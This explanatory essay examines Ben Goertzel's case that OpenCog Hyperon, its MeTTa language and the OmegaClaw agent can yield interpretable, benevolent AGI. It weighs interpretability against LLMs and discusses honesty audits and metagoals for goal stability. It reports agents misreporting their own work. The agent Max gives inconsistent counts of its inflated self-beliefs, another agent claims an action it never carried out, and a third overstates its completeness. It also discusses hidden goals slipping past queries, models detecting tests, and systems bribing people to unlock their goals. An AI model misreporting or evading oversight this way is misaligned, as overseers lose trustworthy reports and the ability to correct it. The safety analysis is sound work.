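# Ben Goertzel's case for OpenCog Hyperon as a route to beneficial AGI

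## What is OpenCog Hyperon, and how does it work?

OpenCog Hyperon is an open-source software framework for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Its developers store facts, rules and programs in one large graph, and they want several kinds of reasoning and learning to work on that graph at once. A large language model (LLM), by contrast, is a neural network trained to predict text, then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Ben Goertzel, who leads the Hyperon project, argues in his Substack newsletter, Eurykosmotron, that a system like Hyperon can reach human-level intelligence, and that people can make it benevolent more reliably than they can an LLM. The strength of his argument depends a good deal on what the software does and how much of it exists.

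Goertzel helped popularise the term AGI. He and Cassio Pennachin used it as the title of a book they edited in 2007, after the researcher Shane Legg suggested it. He chairs the AGI Society and the OpenCog Foundation, and says in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that he has led the annual AGI research conference since 2006. IT Brief Australia also names him as chief executive of SingularityNET, which runs a decentralised marketplace for AI services, and of the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, which describes itself as a collective of Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS. The alliance has a crypto token, ASI, and Shapira's *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, a podcast debate from the first half of 2026, includes a segment on the token's economics. Goertzel's organisations therefore stand to gain if investors think well of Hyperon. That does not make his arguments wrong, but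 it is a reason for caution, as is the fact that nearly every technical account of Hyperon comes from people who work on it.

### From Webmind to Hyperon

Hyperon is the fourth in a line of systems based on the idea, which Goertzel took partly from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, that a mind is a collection of patterns that recognise patterns in themselves and in the world. *OpenCog Hyperon*, the project's white paper (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), describes the history. In the early 1990s Goertzel wrote self-organising pattern recognisers in the programming language Haskell. They produced nothing practical, and he wondered whether they were too small. In the late 1990s, with Webmind, he tried to increase the scale by running many software agents across the internet, but the infrastructure of the time was inadequate.

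Webmind had looped through agents, each with its own functions. Its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, instead looped through cognitive processes, such as logical reasoning and pattern mining, which all acted on a single shared store, the Atomspace. This design suited ordinary computers, which keep memory and processor separate. Novamente led to research papers and a few limited deployments in language processing and signal analysis. In 2008, the team released large parts of the code as OpenCog.

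By about 2020 OpenCog was proving hard to scale and use. Two of its developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, had connected it to the deep-learning library Torch and found that OpenCog ran much slower than the neural software, especially on graphics processors. The developers decided to start again almost from scratch. The older system is now called OpenCog Classic.

The biggest change in the rewrite was a new programming language, MeTTa. In OpenCog Classic, the component that searched the Atomspace, Linas Vepstas's Pattern Matcher, had gradually taken on programming functions and changed the Atomspace while searching it. Hyperon's designers limited the matcher to searching and moved the program logic into MeTTa, which wraps around it. They also designed the new Atomspace to spread over many machines and work more closely with neural networks. The ASI Alliance released Hyperon AGI Framework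 Alpha 1 at Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2025. "Alpha" usually means early, unstable software, and the OpenCog Hyperon tutorials still carry a note that the project is under active development.

### The Atomspace

The Atomspace is a metagraph. In an ordinary graph, each link joins two nodes. In a hypergraph, a link can join any number of nodes. In a metagraph, a link can also join other links, which lets the Atomspace represent statements about statements. For example, one link can record that Tom is Bob's parent, and a second link, from Ann to the first link, can record that Ann doubts it.

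An ordinary graph database can imitate this with helper nodes. Potapov explains in the white paper that the usual search algorithms would then have to treat those nodes as special cases, and that no existing query engine supported the matching MeTTa needs. So the team wrote its own store.

Everything in the store is an atom, and there are four kinds:

- A symbol is a bare name, such as `Tom`.
- A variable begins with a dollar sign, as in `$x`, and stands for something yet to be found.
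- An expression is a list of atoms in brackets, such as `(Parent Tom Bob)`. It does the work of a link, and it can contain other expressions.
- A grounded atom wraps something from outside the language, which may be a number, a Python function or a whole neural network.

### MeTTa and a worked example

MeTTa is short for Meta Type Talk. Programmers can attach types to atoms, such as "number" or "list of three numbers", and can build type systems inside the language. "Metta" is also the Pali word for loving-kindness, and Goertzel remarked in *Meta Type Talk (Hyperon) language description online* (October 2021) that this has some resonance with the ethics of AGI.

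Here is a complete program:

```
(Parent Tom Bob)
(Parent Bob Ann)
!(match &self (, (Parent Tom $y) (Parent $y $z)) $z)
```

The interpreter reads the code one atom at a time. According to TrueAGI's *MeTTa language specification*, the interpreter evaluates an atom if it has an exclamation mark in front, and otherwise adds it to the Atomspace. The first two lines therefore store two facts.

The third line runs `match`, which takes a place to search, a pattern and a template for the answer. The place is `&self`, the program's own Atomspace. The comma means that both halves of the pattern must fit, with each variable keeping the same value throughout. The first half, `(Parent Tom $y)`, fits `(Parent Tom Bob)` if `$y` is Bob, but it can't fit `(Parent Bob Ann)`, because Tom and Bob are different symbols. The second half then becomes `(Parent Bob $z)`, which fits `(Parent Bob Ann)` if `$z` is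 Ann. The template is `$z`, so the program returns `Ann`, Tom's grandchild.

The interpreter does not store this answer unless the program adds it. A query can also have several answers. With a third fact, `(Parent Bob Carl)`, the same line would return both Ann and Carl.

Stored atoms can contain variables too, which lets the Atomspace hold general rules. One of the white paper's examples stores `(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))` and then searches for `(Implies (Human Socrates) $y)`. The two match if `$x` is Socrates and `$y` is `(Mortal Socrates)`, so the search produces a conclusion that nobody had written down. Matching with variables on both sides is called unification.

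### Programs as data

A MeTTa function is also an atom in the store. The white paper has a small program about frogs, and this one, about ducks, works the same way:

```
(= (quacks Dora) True)
(= (swims Dora) True)
(= (duck $x) (and (quacks $x) (swims $x)))
(= (feathered $x) (duck $x))
!(feathered Dora)
```

To evaluate `(feathered Dora)`, the interpreter searches the Atomspace for an equality whose left side matches. It finds the last rule, replaces the expression with `(duck Dora)`, and searches again. This leads it to check whether Dora quacks and swims, and the result is `True`. Running a program therefore consists of repeated searches of the Atomspace, which also holds the facts.

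The interpreter can also use the rules in reverse. Given `(if (feathered $x) $x (no-answer))`, it looks for a value of `$x` that makes the condition true and returns Dora. The program has no facts about Sam, so the interpreter reduces `(feathered Sam)` to `(and (quacks Sam) (swims Sam))`, which it can't resolve, and stops there instead of returning False.

Since the rules are ordinary atoms, any program with access to the store can look them up with `match`, as the first example did with parents, and can also change them. The line `!(remove-atom &self (= (quacks Dora) True))` deletes the first rule, so `(feathered Dora)` no longer comes out as True. Another function, `add-atom`, adds new rules. The MeTTa stdlib reference page *Atomspace Interaction* also illustrates `remove-atom` by deleting a stored rule. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting* (2021) formalizes this mathematically by treating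 a MeTTa program as a set of rules for rewriting a metagraph. The rules are themselves metagraphs, so they can rewrite one another. Goertzel means this when he describes MeTTa as a language for self-modification, in which a system changes its own code, memory or goals.

A MeTTa program cannot fully inspect all the code it uses. Potapov's reason for not writing Hyperon as a Python library was that the system could not reason over Python code as it does over atoms, but grounded atoms reintroduce that kind of code. A program can find out how many arguments a MeTTa function takes by querying its definition. For a grounded function, including `match`, it has to rely on whatever description the library's author supplied. The interpreter has a similar limit. The developers wrote it in a smaller core language, minimal MeTTa, which TrueAGI notes cannot be implemented in pure MeTTa.

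The language's flexibility also causes problems for the people who read and write it. In the white paper, Adam Vandervorst, another of the developers, starts with `(= (succ $x) (S $x))`, which defines the successor of a number. Renaming the symbols, including the equals sign, turns it into `(If (Has $money) (make $money))`, which has the same structure but none of the original meaning. Vandervorst also recalls a developer who had used the comma to mean a pair, and whose code broke when the team gave the comma its special role inside `match`. Better editors and warnings could help with both problems, but Vandervorst expects them to take considerable work.

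### The parts of the planned mind

The mind that Goertzel wants to run on the infrastructure described so far is a separate design, called CogPrime in the white paper and PRIMUS in his 2026 posts. Of its many parts, four kinds matter most here.

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) reason with uncertain statements and estimate how likely each conclusion is and how much evidence supports it. MOSES evolves programs by testing many small candidates on a task, keeping the best and varying them to make the next batch. Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) allocate computing effort by giving atoms a sort of currency and directing processing to those that hold the most. Neural networks handle perception and language. Potapov suggests treating even an LLM as a specialised module, comparable to a reflex or an instinct, controlled by explicit knowledge and reasoning.

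Goertzel expects these parts to help one another when they share an Atomspace, which he calls "cognitive synergy." He bases the idea on a claim that when the brain gets stuck on a problem in one kind of memory, it translates the problem into another kind, where different learning mechanisms can work on it. Suppose PLN, partway through an argument, faces a million possible next steps. ECAN could narrow them to the few that involve currently important atoms, a neural network could guess which of those look promising, and MOSES could evolve a rule for choosing among them next time. Each would leave its results in the Atomspace, where PLN could use them.

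In 2020 Goertzel concluded from his mathematical work that two families of operations on metagraphs, folding and unfolding, could approximate all the algorithms his approach needs. If so, a MeTTa interpreter that folds and unfolds metagraphs quickly would speed up all those algorithms.

Whether the synergy appears in practice is an open question, and one that is hard to test. Perhaps twenty mechanisms together would produce a leap in ability that any nineteen would not, so a disappointing result with ten would prove little. Goertzel raises this objection himself in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (the initials stand for recursive self-improvement and artificial superintelligence). He answers that a worthwhile component should improve some measurable abilities on its own, even if its full benefit comes later. That is a reasonable answer, and it gives critics a standard for judging each component.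 He also concedes that the PRIMUS mechanisms "might fail to synergize".

### OmegaClaw

Outsiders had little of Hyperon to try until 2026, when OmegaClaw was introduced. OmegaClaw is an agent that combines an LLM with a control loop in MeTTa and a symbolic memory. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel calls it the first product of the Hyperon research that an average person can sit down and chat with. The project began when Goertzel asked his colleague Patrick Hammer whether they could use MeTTa to make something nicer than OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an LLM operate a computer. Hammer wrote the first couple of hundred lines, plus a dozen or so of TypeScript.

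The project uses an external LLM. The ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core*, the project's readme file, lists Anthropic's Claude models as the default and OpenAI's models, two services from the alliance's own members and locally run models as alternatives. The control loop is about 200 lines of MeTTa. Memory has three tiers: working memory, long-term memory and the Atomspace.

*Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a Fetch.ai guide to the April 2026 version, includes enough settings to show how a turn works. The loop assembles a prompt that includes the last 30,000 characters of the agent's history, the results of its latest actions and a list of its skills, such as searching the web, running a shell command or querying memory. The LLM picks a skill, and the loop carries it out and adds the result to the next prompt. After a person sends a message, the agent can continue for up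 to 50 turns. It then idles and wakes every ten minutes for one more turn, so it can return to an unfinished task without a reminder.

The agent's skills also include symbolic reasoning, for which it has two engines, PLN and Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL). NAL comes from Pei Wang, a member of the old Novamente team. In the April version, the LLM directed both engines and called them when needed, which was close to the reverse of the arrangement Potapov had recommended in 2023. By August, Goertzel was describing a gradual shift of control from the LLM to structures in the Atomspace.

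The code does use MeTTa's capacity for self-rewriting, though in the clearest example, a mundane one, a helper function called `configure` adds a rule to the program's own Atomspace that equates a setting's name with a value. In its disclaimer, the alliance goes much further, warning users that OmegaClaw may "modify its own skills, memory, and operational logic at runtime". MeTTa makes up less of the code than talk of a MeTTa agent might suggest. One public copy of the repository from May 2026 is 76 per cent Python and 16 per cent MeTTa. The loop runs on PeTTa, a version of MeTTa that relies on the much older logic language Prolog, rather than on the Rust interpreter that had been the main focus of Hyperon's development.

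In 2026, OmegaClaw used the Atomspace, MeTTa, PLN and NAL, which Goertzel acknowledges is "a fairly modest helping of Hyperon machinery". The agent lacked sophisticated control over which inferences to pursue, a way to invent new concepts, and the planned neural layer that would link an LLM's internal activity to structures in the Atomspace. The PRIMUS mechanisms planned for integration included economic attention (ECAN) and evolutionary program learning (MOSES).

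The plan for adding them, as of early August 2026, is OmegaHive. A group of OmegaClaw agents would take one mechanism from the research literature, code it and compare the new version with the version it was built from under matched conditions. The team would then promote the mechanism, set it aside or reject it, and move on to the next. Preliminary versions were already running, but the tests were not ready. Goertzel's team had found that it lacked a suitable set of cognitive tasks, and had sketched ten environments that the agents would help to build, including a maze, a robot garden and a virtual science laboratory.

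It is also unclear how much the Hyperon layer already contributes. Goertzel reports "more sense of a there there" with these agents than with an ordinary chatbot, but a near-continuous loop, persistent memory, the wording of the prompts or the LLM itself could each produce that impression. *Architectural Comparison*, a draft from within the ASI Alliance, describes this problem and proposes measures such as how many cycles an agent sticks to a goal it chose and whether it uses its symbolic tools without prompting. A commenter on an earlier Goertzel post about OpenClaw had built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Code instead, and had got useful memory across conversations from tiered files alone, though long tasks still needed human checkpoints. A fair test would compare OmegaClaw with an agent of that kind, with the same LLM in both.

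### A guide to the posts

Goertzel has made his case piecemeal, mostly in his newsletter, Eurykosmotron. The fullest technical account is the October 2023 white paper. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, 2025) is an eleven-page version that he presented at the AGI conference in Reykjavik in August 2025. The newsletter's archive page gives exact dates for posts up to October 2025. The 2026 dates are those by which search engines had indexed each post, so the posts themselves could be older, and *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* may well predate *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*.

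| Date | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2023 | *Is ChatGPT Real Progress Toward Human-Level AGI?* | Goertzel's answer: very little, because the core of cognition is missing |
| 9 July 2023 | *Why the Good Guys Will Usually Win* | Sketch of an argument that good agents tend to prevail |
| 25 November 2023 | *A Beneficial AGI Manifesto* | Why to build beneficial AGI sooner rather than later |
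| 21 May 2024 | *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept* | Reply to the paper *Toward Guaranteed Safe AI* |
| 2 and 3 October 2024 | Two posts on OpenAI's o1 model | A big step, "But Not Exactly Towards AGI" |
| 27 November 2024 | *Introducing Hyperseed-1* | A small set of core concepts for guiding inference |
| 1 October 2025 | *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* | Reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone |
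| By 15 April 2026 | Goertzel's post on OpenClaw | OpenClaw's limitations, and a plan to join it to Hyperon |
| By 8 May 2026 | *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* | A call for researchers, operators and investors |
| By 8 August 2026 | *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* | The OmegaHive plan |
| By 25 August 2026 | *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* | OmegaClaw's origins, and a dialogue with one agent about honesty |

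## Is Hyperon easier to understand than a large language model?

Goertzel thinks people could watch an AGI built on Hyperon more closely than one built on an LLM, and that this would make it safer. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* he calls this property observability. He wants people to be able to tell what a near-AGI is doing, spot when it is becoming dangerous, check whether it has rewritten its own code, and notice if someone has copied it. He distinguishes this from control, since an operator who can switch a machine off may still know little about what it is doing.

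He describes the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs, as "pretty much a black box" whose goals people have to infer from its behaviour. In Hyperon they could read PLN's chains of inference, query the Atomspace, look at the programs that MOSES evolves and trace how ECAN moves attention between atoms. He also expects Hyperon to improve in small steps that people could follow. Later in the post Goertzel names the weakest points of his case, which concern attackers, well-funded rivals and the capture of the network's governance. He does not mention among them the possibility that a full-sized Hyperon would be too complicated to understand.

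### One readable inference

Suppose a zoo keeps these records:

- 80 per cent of the animals at its pool are birds.
- 90 per cent of its birds can fly.
- 30 per cent of all its animals are birds.
- 40 per cent of all its animals can fly, because it also keeps bats and butterflies.

How likely is it that an animal at the pool can fly? Let A stand for pool animals, B for birds and C for animals that can fly. PLN gives each statement a strength, its estimated probability, so "pool animals are birds" has strength s_AB = 0.8. It also gives each term a probability, so s_B = 0.3. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, sets out the standard formula for a deduction:

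```
s_AC = s_AB·s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B·s_BC) / (1 − s_B)
```

The first part covers the pool animals that are birds, and equals 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second covers the 20 per cent that are not birds. To estimate what share of those can fly, the formula subtracts the flying birds from all the zoo's fliers (0.4 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.13) and divides by the share of zoo animals that are not birds (0.7). The result is about 0.19, and 20 per cent of that is about 0.04. Adding the two parts gives about 0.76.

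A reader can check every number here, change one and rerun the inference. PLN also gives each statement a confidence, which reflects how much evidence supports it. In the simplest case, PLN multiplies the premises' confidences, so premises at 0.9 and 0.5 give a conclusion at 0.45.

The formula assumes that birds at the pool are as likely to fly as birds elsewhere in the zoo, and makes the same assumption about the other animals. If the pool birds are all penguins, at most 20 per cent of the pool animals can fly, so 0.76 is far too high. Goertzel accepts that the assumption is crude. Two other formulas also give answers that are far too high in the penguin case. An alternative PLN formula, which treats concepts as circles in a space of features, gives 0.72, and the formula he quotes for NARS, the reasoning system that uses NAL, gives about 0.73.

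Reading one chain also may not let someone predict the next, because PLN doesn't need a consistent overall view of the world. It can draw on partly contradictory knowledge to build a consistent model of whatever it is working on, so two chains might reach conflicting conclusions even if both are readable.

### What a label proves

The zoo example is easy to follow partly because the reader knows what "bird" and "fly" mean, but the software doesn't use that knowledge. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned AI researchers about this in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, where he objected to "wishful mnemonics". Paine (2009) explains these in a blog post as names for what programmers would like a program to do, rather than what it does.

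McDermott gives the example of a programmer who names a program's main loop `UNDERSTAND`. His advice, quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), was to rename it `G0034` and see whether it still seemed to understand anything. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, repeats another of his examples, a link recording that happiness is a state of mind. Renaming "state of mind" turns the link into `IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073)`, which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious".

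The duck program from the previous section would fare no better. Its main rule could become:

```
(= (g3 $x) (and (g1 $x) (g2 $x)))
```

If the programmer renamed the other atoms to match, the interpreter would do the same work, but a reader could no longer tell that it had anything to do with ducks. People would learn just as little from the name `BenefitHumans` until they checked what that goal caused the system to do. According to Paine, McDermott spent three pages on the misuse of "is a" links, and PLN's deductions depend on such links.

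Wentworth (2022) goes further in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He argues that the mathematics of a small causal diagram of rain, a sprinkler and a wet pavement could also describe room temperature, exercise and sleep, so the diagram is harder to interpret than it looks. On this view, interpreting a system requires people to connect its internal parts to things in the world. Checking that a node labelled "tree" tracks trees is then the same task as checking a neuron that seems to respond to them, and Wentworth thinks researchers are no better at one than the other.

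That argument works against labels, but much of Goertzel's claim survives it. If every name were scrambled, a PLN chain would still show which premises led to a conclusion and by which rule, and a tester could delete a premise and see what changed. In a neural network, researchers first have to work out which numbers amount to a premise. Programmers can also tie a label to something outside the program. If a camera module adds a `Bird` atom only when its image classifier recognises a bird, the label is as reliable as the classifier. McDermott condemned programmers who used such names, but only "until proven innocent", so testing can vindicate a label.

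### Millions of links

People wrote the duck rules by hand. An AGI would have to learn most of what it knew, and nobody would choose sensible names for millions of learned atoms. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) argues that the difficulty of understanding such systems comes from the subject matter rather than from neural networks. A model that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 has to represent nearly everything people write about. 1a3orn predicts that this knowledge will be hard to understand at first, whatever form it takes.

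A person reading one link a second for eight hours a day would need about 35 days to read a million links and about 95 years to read a billion. The reader would then know what each link contained, but very little about how the links worked together.

Searching is quicker but finds only what the searcher asks for. The query `(match &self (Goal $x) $x)` returns everything stored in the form `(Goal ...)`. It would miss an aim that arose from thousands of small rules and attention settings, none of them marked as a goal. Goertzel's own notion of goal possession, discussed in the next section, allows a system to keep a goal after its explicit statement is deleted. MOSES raises a similar difficulty. It evolves programs, as Goertzel points out, but a program that nobody designed can be long, tangled and hard to follow.

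1a3orn also argues that, among the known ways to build general intelligence, matrix operations that run in step are the easiest to study, because researchers can copy the whole network. Systems whose parts run at different times are usually much harder to interpret. This could count against Hyperon, which Goertzel wants to run across many independently owned machines. One process might change an atom while an auditor was reading another atom that depended on it. Good logs would help, but the auditor would first have to reconstruct the order of events.

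The best reply is that a symbolic system may need fewer parts than a neural network to do the same job. A commenter on Wentworth's post wrote that five parameters are obviously easier to understand than 5,000, but that a system with a trillion parameters is no more really interpretable than one with a quadrillion. Hyperon also restricts how it does some of its reasoning. Someone who finds a PLN conclusion already knows what kind of step produced it, whereas establishing the same thing about a neural network would be a considerable discovery. This gives Hyperon a real advantage, but how large an advantage depends on how compactly the system stores what it learns, and Hyperon has not yet learned enough for anyone to measure that.

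### The LLM inside the agent

OmegaClaw still relies on an LLM for much of its reasoning. If the LLM supplies the premise that 90 per cent of birds can fly, users can trace exactly how PLN used the 0.9, but not why the LLM produced that number or omitted exceptions such as penguins.

OmegaClaw keeps a record of its actions, but so do many ordinary LLM agents. The agent is currently about as transparent as its LLM, apart from the reasoning and memory it keeps in symbolic form. Goertzel can reply that this is temporary, since he plans to shift control to the Atomspace.

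"Black box" is also too strong a description of LLMs in 2026. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have traced some behaviours to particular components, such as the induction head, which helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 researchers could also use sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into more readable features, on models with billions of parameters.

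In May 2026 Anthropic published *natural language autoencoders*, a method that describes an LLM's internal activity in English. One copy of its model Claude turns activations, the numbers inside the network, into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. A more accurate reconstruction means the text preserved more of the original information. The method helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

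It can also pick up things that a model's answers leave out. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the explanations showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested in 26 per cent of transcripts from SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. Anthropic's interpretability team has separately described a "mental workspace" in Claude for thoughts that do not appear in its output.

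McDermott's objection applies to these explanations too. Since nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes, Anthropic can't check a description of it directly. Dubach notes that the training began with text in which an older Claude model imagined what a model's thoughts would sound like, so the explanations' tone of inner monologue comes partly from that text. In tests where investigators had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, the method succeeded only 12 to 15 per cent of the time, though this was four to five times the rate of the alternatives. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* adds that investigators could succeed even without the model's training data.

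*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. The strongest method, which changes activations and observes the effect, is slow, and faster methods are less exact. Barez and colleagues say that people still don't understand how neural networks work and can't reliably control what they do. Some researchers have therefore lowered their aims. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes a turn towards testable tasks on current models.

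For a single symbolic deduction, then, Hyperon is far easier to read, because the record is exact. The comparison is less favourable to Hyperon on the question that worries people most, whether a powerful system has a hidden aim. LLM researchers have tested their tools on that question, with modest results. Goertzel reports no equivalent test of Hyperon, although one would be fairly simple to design. One team could plant a bad goal in a large Atomspace, without an obvious name, and another could try to find it.

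### Max Botnick's audit

The closest thing to a test so far is a conversation Goertzel recounts in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* with Max Botnick, the first agent built on OmegaClaw. Max runs on SingularityNET's internal chat server. Patrick Hammer had told Max that honesty is the best policy, and Goertzel wanted to explain that there are exceptions, such as when a robber asks how much money you have. Max seemed confused, so Goertzel wrote it a paper of about 30 pages, mostly using GPT-5.5-Pro, with some help from Claude and Gemini.

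The paper argues that a sufficiently reflective agent has little to gain from deceiving itself. People sometimes lie better if they believe the lie, but an agent that keeps its evidence separate from its outward behaviour could act as if something were true, during a negotiation for example, without changing what it believed.

Max objected that an agent might not know which of its beliefs were dishonest. It might keep its beliefs in separate compartments, each consistent with the evidence inside it, and never notice that beliefs in different compartments contradicted one another. Penalties for dishonesty would then have no effect, because the agent could not count defects it had not detected. Max proposed regular audits that compared beliefs across compartments, whether or not the agent suspected a problem. Goertzel agreed with the objection and revised the paper.

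Max's evidence was an earlier audit of its beliefs about itself, which Hammer had requested. Max recorded seven beliefs as honestly as it could, and a colleague named Kevin then challenged them. Max first reported that five of the seven were inflated and that only Kevin's challenge had exposed them. In a later message, it said that its own audit had caught none of seven inflated beliefs and that Kevin had caught two.

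These counts are inconsistent, and Goertzel repeats both without comment. The difference matters because Max used the second count to estimate θ, the share of hidden defects that an audit exposes. Max reported 0.286, which is two out of seven, but that estimate is correct only if all seven beliefs were inflated. If five were inflated and Kevin caught two, θ was 0.4, and if he caught all five, it was 1. The agent's stored record of the session might show the correct numbers, but Goertzel quotes Max's messages instead.

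Other agents have misjudged themselves in similar ways. *Forage V2* (2026) describes an earlier agent that judged its data collection 100 per cent complete when it had found 15.9 per cent of what was there, because it assumed that nothing existed beyond what it had found. The remedy was to have a separate agent do the evaluation. A commenter on Goertzel's catastrophe post had a similar experience with an agent that reported an action it had never carried out. A separate layer caught the error by checking the state of the system, and the commenter concluded that this check was more useful than a more legible model. Readable memory makes such checks easier, but someone or something other than the agent still has to make them.

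### The honesty bound

The revised paper includes a theorem that limits how dishonest an agent can remain if it undergoes regular audits:

```
H_global ≤ (ε + K_A + 2λζ) / (λθ − B)
```

- H_global is the agent's total honesty defect, including what it can't see.
- θ is the share of hidden defects that the audits expose.
- λ is the penalty for dishonesty.
- ζ is the error, or noise, in the audits.
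- K_A is the relative cost of running them.
- B sets the cost of honest repair.
- ε has no definition in Goertzel's post. It makes sense as a margin of error in the agent's choices.

A comparison of two options produces this inequality. Write H for the total defect. If the agent leaves its defects alone, the audits detect at least θH − ζ, so it pays a penalty of at least λ(θH − ζ). If it repairs them, it pays at most BH for the repairs and K_A for the audits, and noise could still cost it a penalty of λζ. An agent that always chooses within ε of the cheapest option will leave the defects alone only if:

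```
λ(θH − ζ) ≤ BH + K_A + λζ + ε
```

Moving the H terms to the left gives (λθ − B)H ≤ ε + K_A + 2λζ. If λθ is greater than B, dividing by λθ − B gives the bound on H. Otherwise, the penalty the agent expects is too small to make repair worthwhile, and the theorem does not limit H.

Purely for illustration, let λ = 10, B = 1, K_A = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.01, and measure dishonesty from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst possible. The numerator is then 0.5.

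| θ | λθ − B | Upper limit on dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.286 | 1.86 | 0.27 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 1, which rules nothing out |
| 0.1 | 0 | None |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | None |

A heavier penalty helps up to a point, unless θ is zero, in which case no penalty works. With θ at 0.05, raising λ from 10 to 100 lowers the limit to about 0.58. But a heavier penalty also magnifies the noise in the audits, so the limit can never fall below 2ζ/θ, which is 0.4 in this case.

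Max then asked whether audits could raise θ over time by comparing more and more compartments. Goertzel produced a version with repeated audits, in which each round removes at least a fraction αθ of the remaining hidden defect. If α were 0.5 and θ stayed at 0.286, at most about a fifth of the defect would remain after ten rounds. In practice, θ might fall as the audits used up the easy cases. It is also hard to measure, because people would have to know how many defects the audits had missed, and the Forage agent failed to account for the same kind of gap in its data.

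Goertzel was most impressed by how Max connected the paper's new constructs to its own workings. He writes that Max matched them to processes "actually running inside his own mind". In its message, however, Max wrote that the constructs corresponded to a draft. It also explained that an existing check compared its memories with past episodes but did not look for contradictions between contexts.

A few days after the first conversation, Goertzel asked Max whether it could put the ideas into its code. Max replied that it had already built and validated several pieces of new audit code, including the contradiction check, but that "these aren't running in my continuous loop", and it asked whether he wanted them activated. By its own account, then, Max had not yet started using the new code, although according to the post's subtitle the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly".

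## Can Hyperon be given good values that last?

Even if people could read every goal in a Hyperon system, those goals would still have to be good, and stay good while the system rewrote its own code. Goertzel proposes a method for giving an AGI good values, and some mathematics about how it might keep them. The mathematics also applies to bad values, so it is reassuring only if the method works.

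### Raising an AGI

Goertzel described his approach in a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, a podcaster who is far more worried about AI. Shapira published the debate as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Goertzel said developers should start with an architecture that has motives at its core and tries to understand itself and others, rather than wrap an agent around a text predictor. They should include compassion and benefit to others among the system's top goals. People should then raise the system by working with it on beneficial projects as it matures. Goertzel compares this to bringing up children, and thinks it is no harder than other major engineering projects, such as building a laptop or a bridge.

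Goertzel had already proposed much the same thing in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange with the then director of the Singularity Institute. He planned to build a roughly human-like mind with friendly goals and then raise it "in a caring way and integrate it into society". In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (October 2025), he names education, healthcare and science as suitable work for a young AGI. He concedes that the approach "doesn't guarantee safety", but claims it is more likely to lead to a good outcome than building systems to pursue narrow rewards, such as predicting the next word or raising a company's profits.

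When Goertzel offered his own grown-up children as evidence, Shapira replied that it is hard to tell how much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is built in, and said this is why the architecture matters. But developers would then have to build in the capacity that evolution gave human children. They may also have little time to teach the system good values, since Goertzel expects a human-level AGI to improve itself much faster than people have improved AI so far.

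In the Hacker News discussion of Goertzel's post, mirrored on frontpage, one commenter also criticized the analogy, asking how anyone could be sure of raising every AGI well when people can't do it reliably with children. Another thought this standard was too strict, because a varied group of AGIs would only need to do their "parents" more good than harm overall. This looser standard works for human families partly because no single child can overpower everyone else.

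### Goals about goals

A system that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite its goals. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) rejects the usual remedies, including locking part of the code and having one AI guard another. He expects an advanced system to work around the locked part, or to persuade or bribe someone to unlock it, and an AI guard would itself need good motives. He proposes a metagoal instead, which is a goal about the system's other goals.

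The simplest metagoal compares the system's goals at regular intervals. Let G(t) be its goals at time t, N the length of an interval, and D a measure of how much two sets of goals differ. The system tries to modify itself so that:

```
D(G(t+N), G(t)) < q · D(G(t), G(t−N)),   where q < 1
```

In other words, each change in its goals must be smaller than the one before. If q is 0.5 and the first change has size 1, the next three must be smaller than 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the total can never reach 2. If q is 0.9, the total could come close to 10. The rule limits how far the goals can move, but it doesn't pull them back to where they started.

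Goertzel expects a small, steady "tremor" in the system's goals, because the environment and the system's own thinking keep disturbing them. The goals would move like a damped spring that keeps getting random kicks. Small changes are harmless if they cancel out, but a hundred changes of 0.01 in the same direction add up to a change of 1, and nobody would notice by looking only at the latest one.

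The argument for stability relies on the contraction mapping theorem, which concerns operations that bring any two starting points closer together. One such operation is "halve the number and add 3". If you start from 0 and repeat it, you get 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and approach 6, as you also would if you started from 100. Goertzel argues that a system following the metagoal would, on average, behave like this and settle into one stable pattern.

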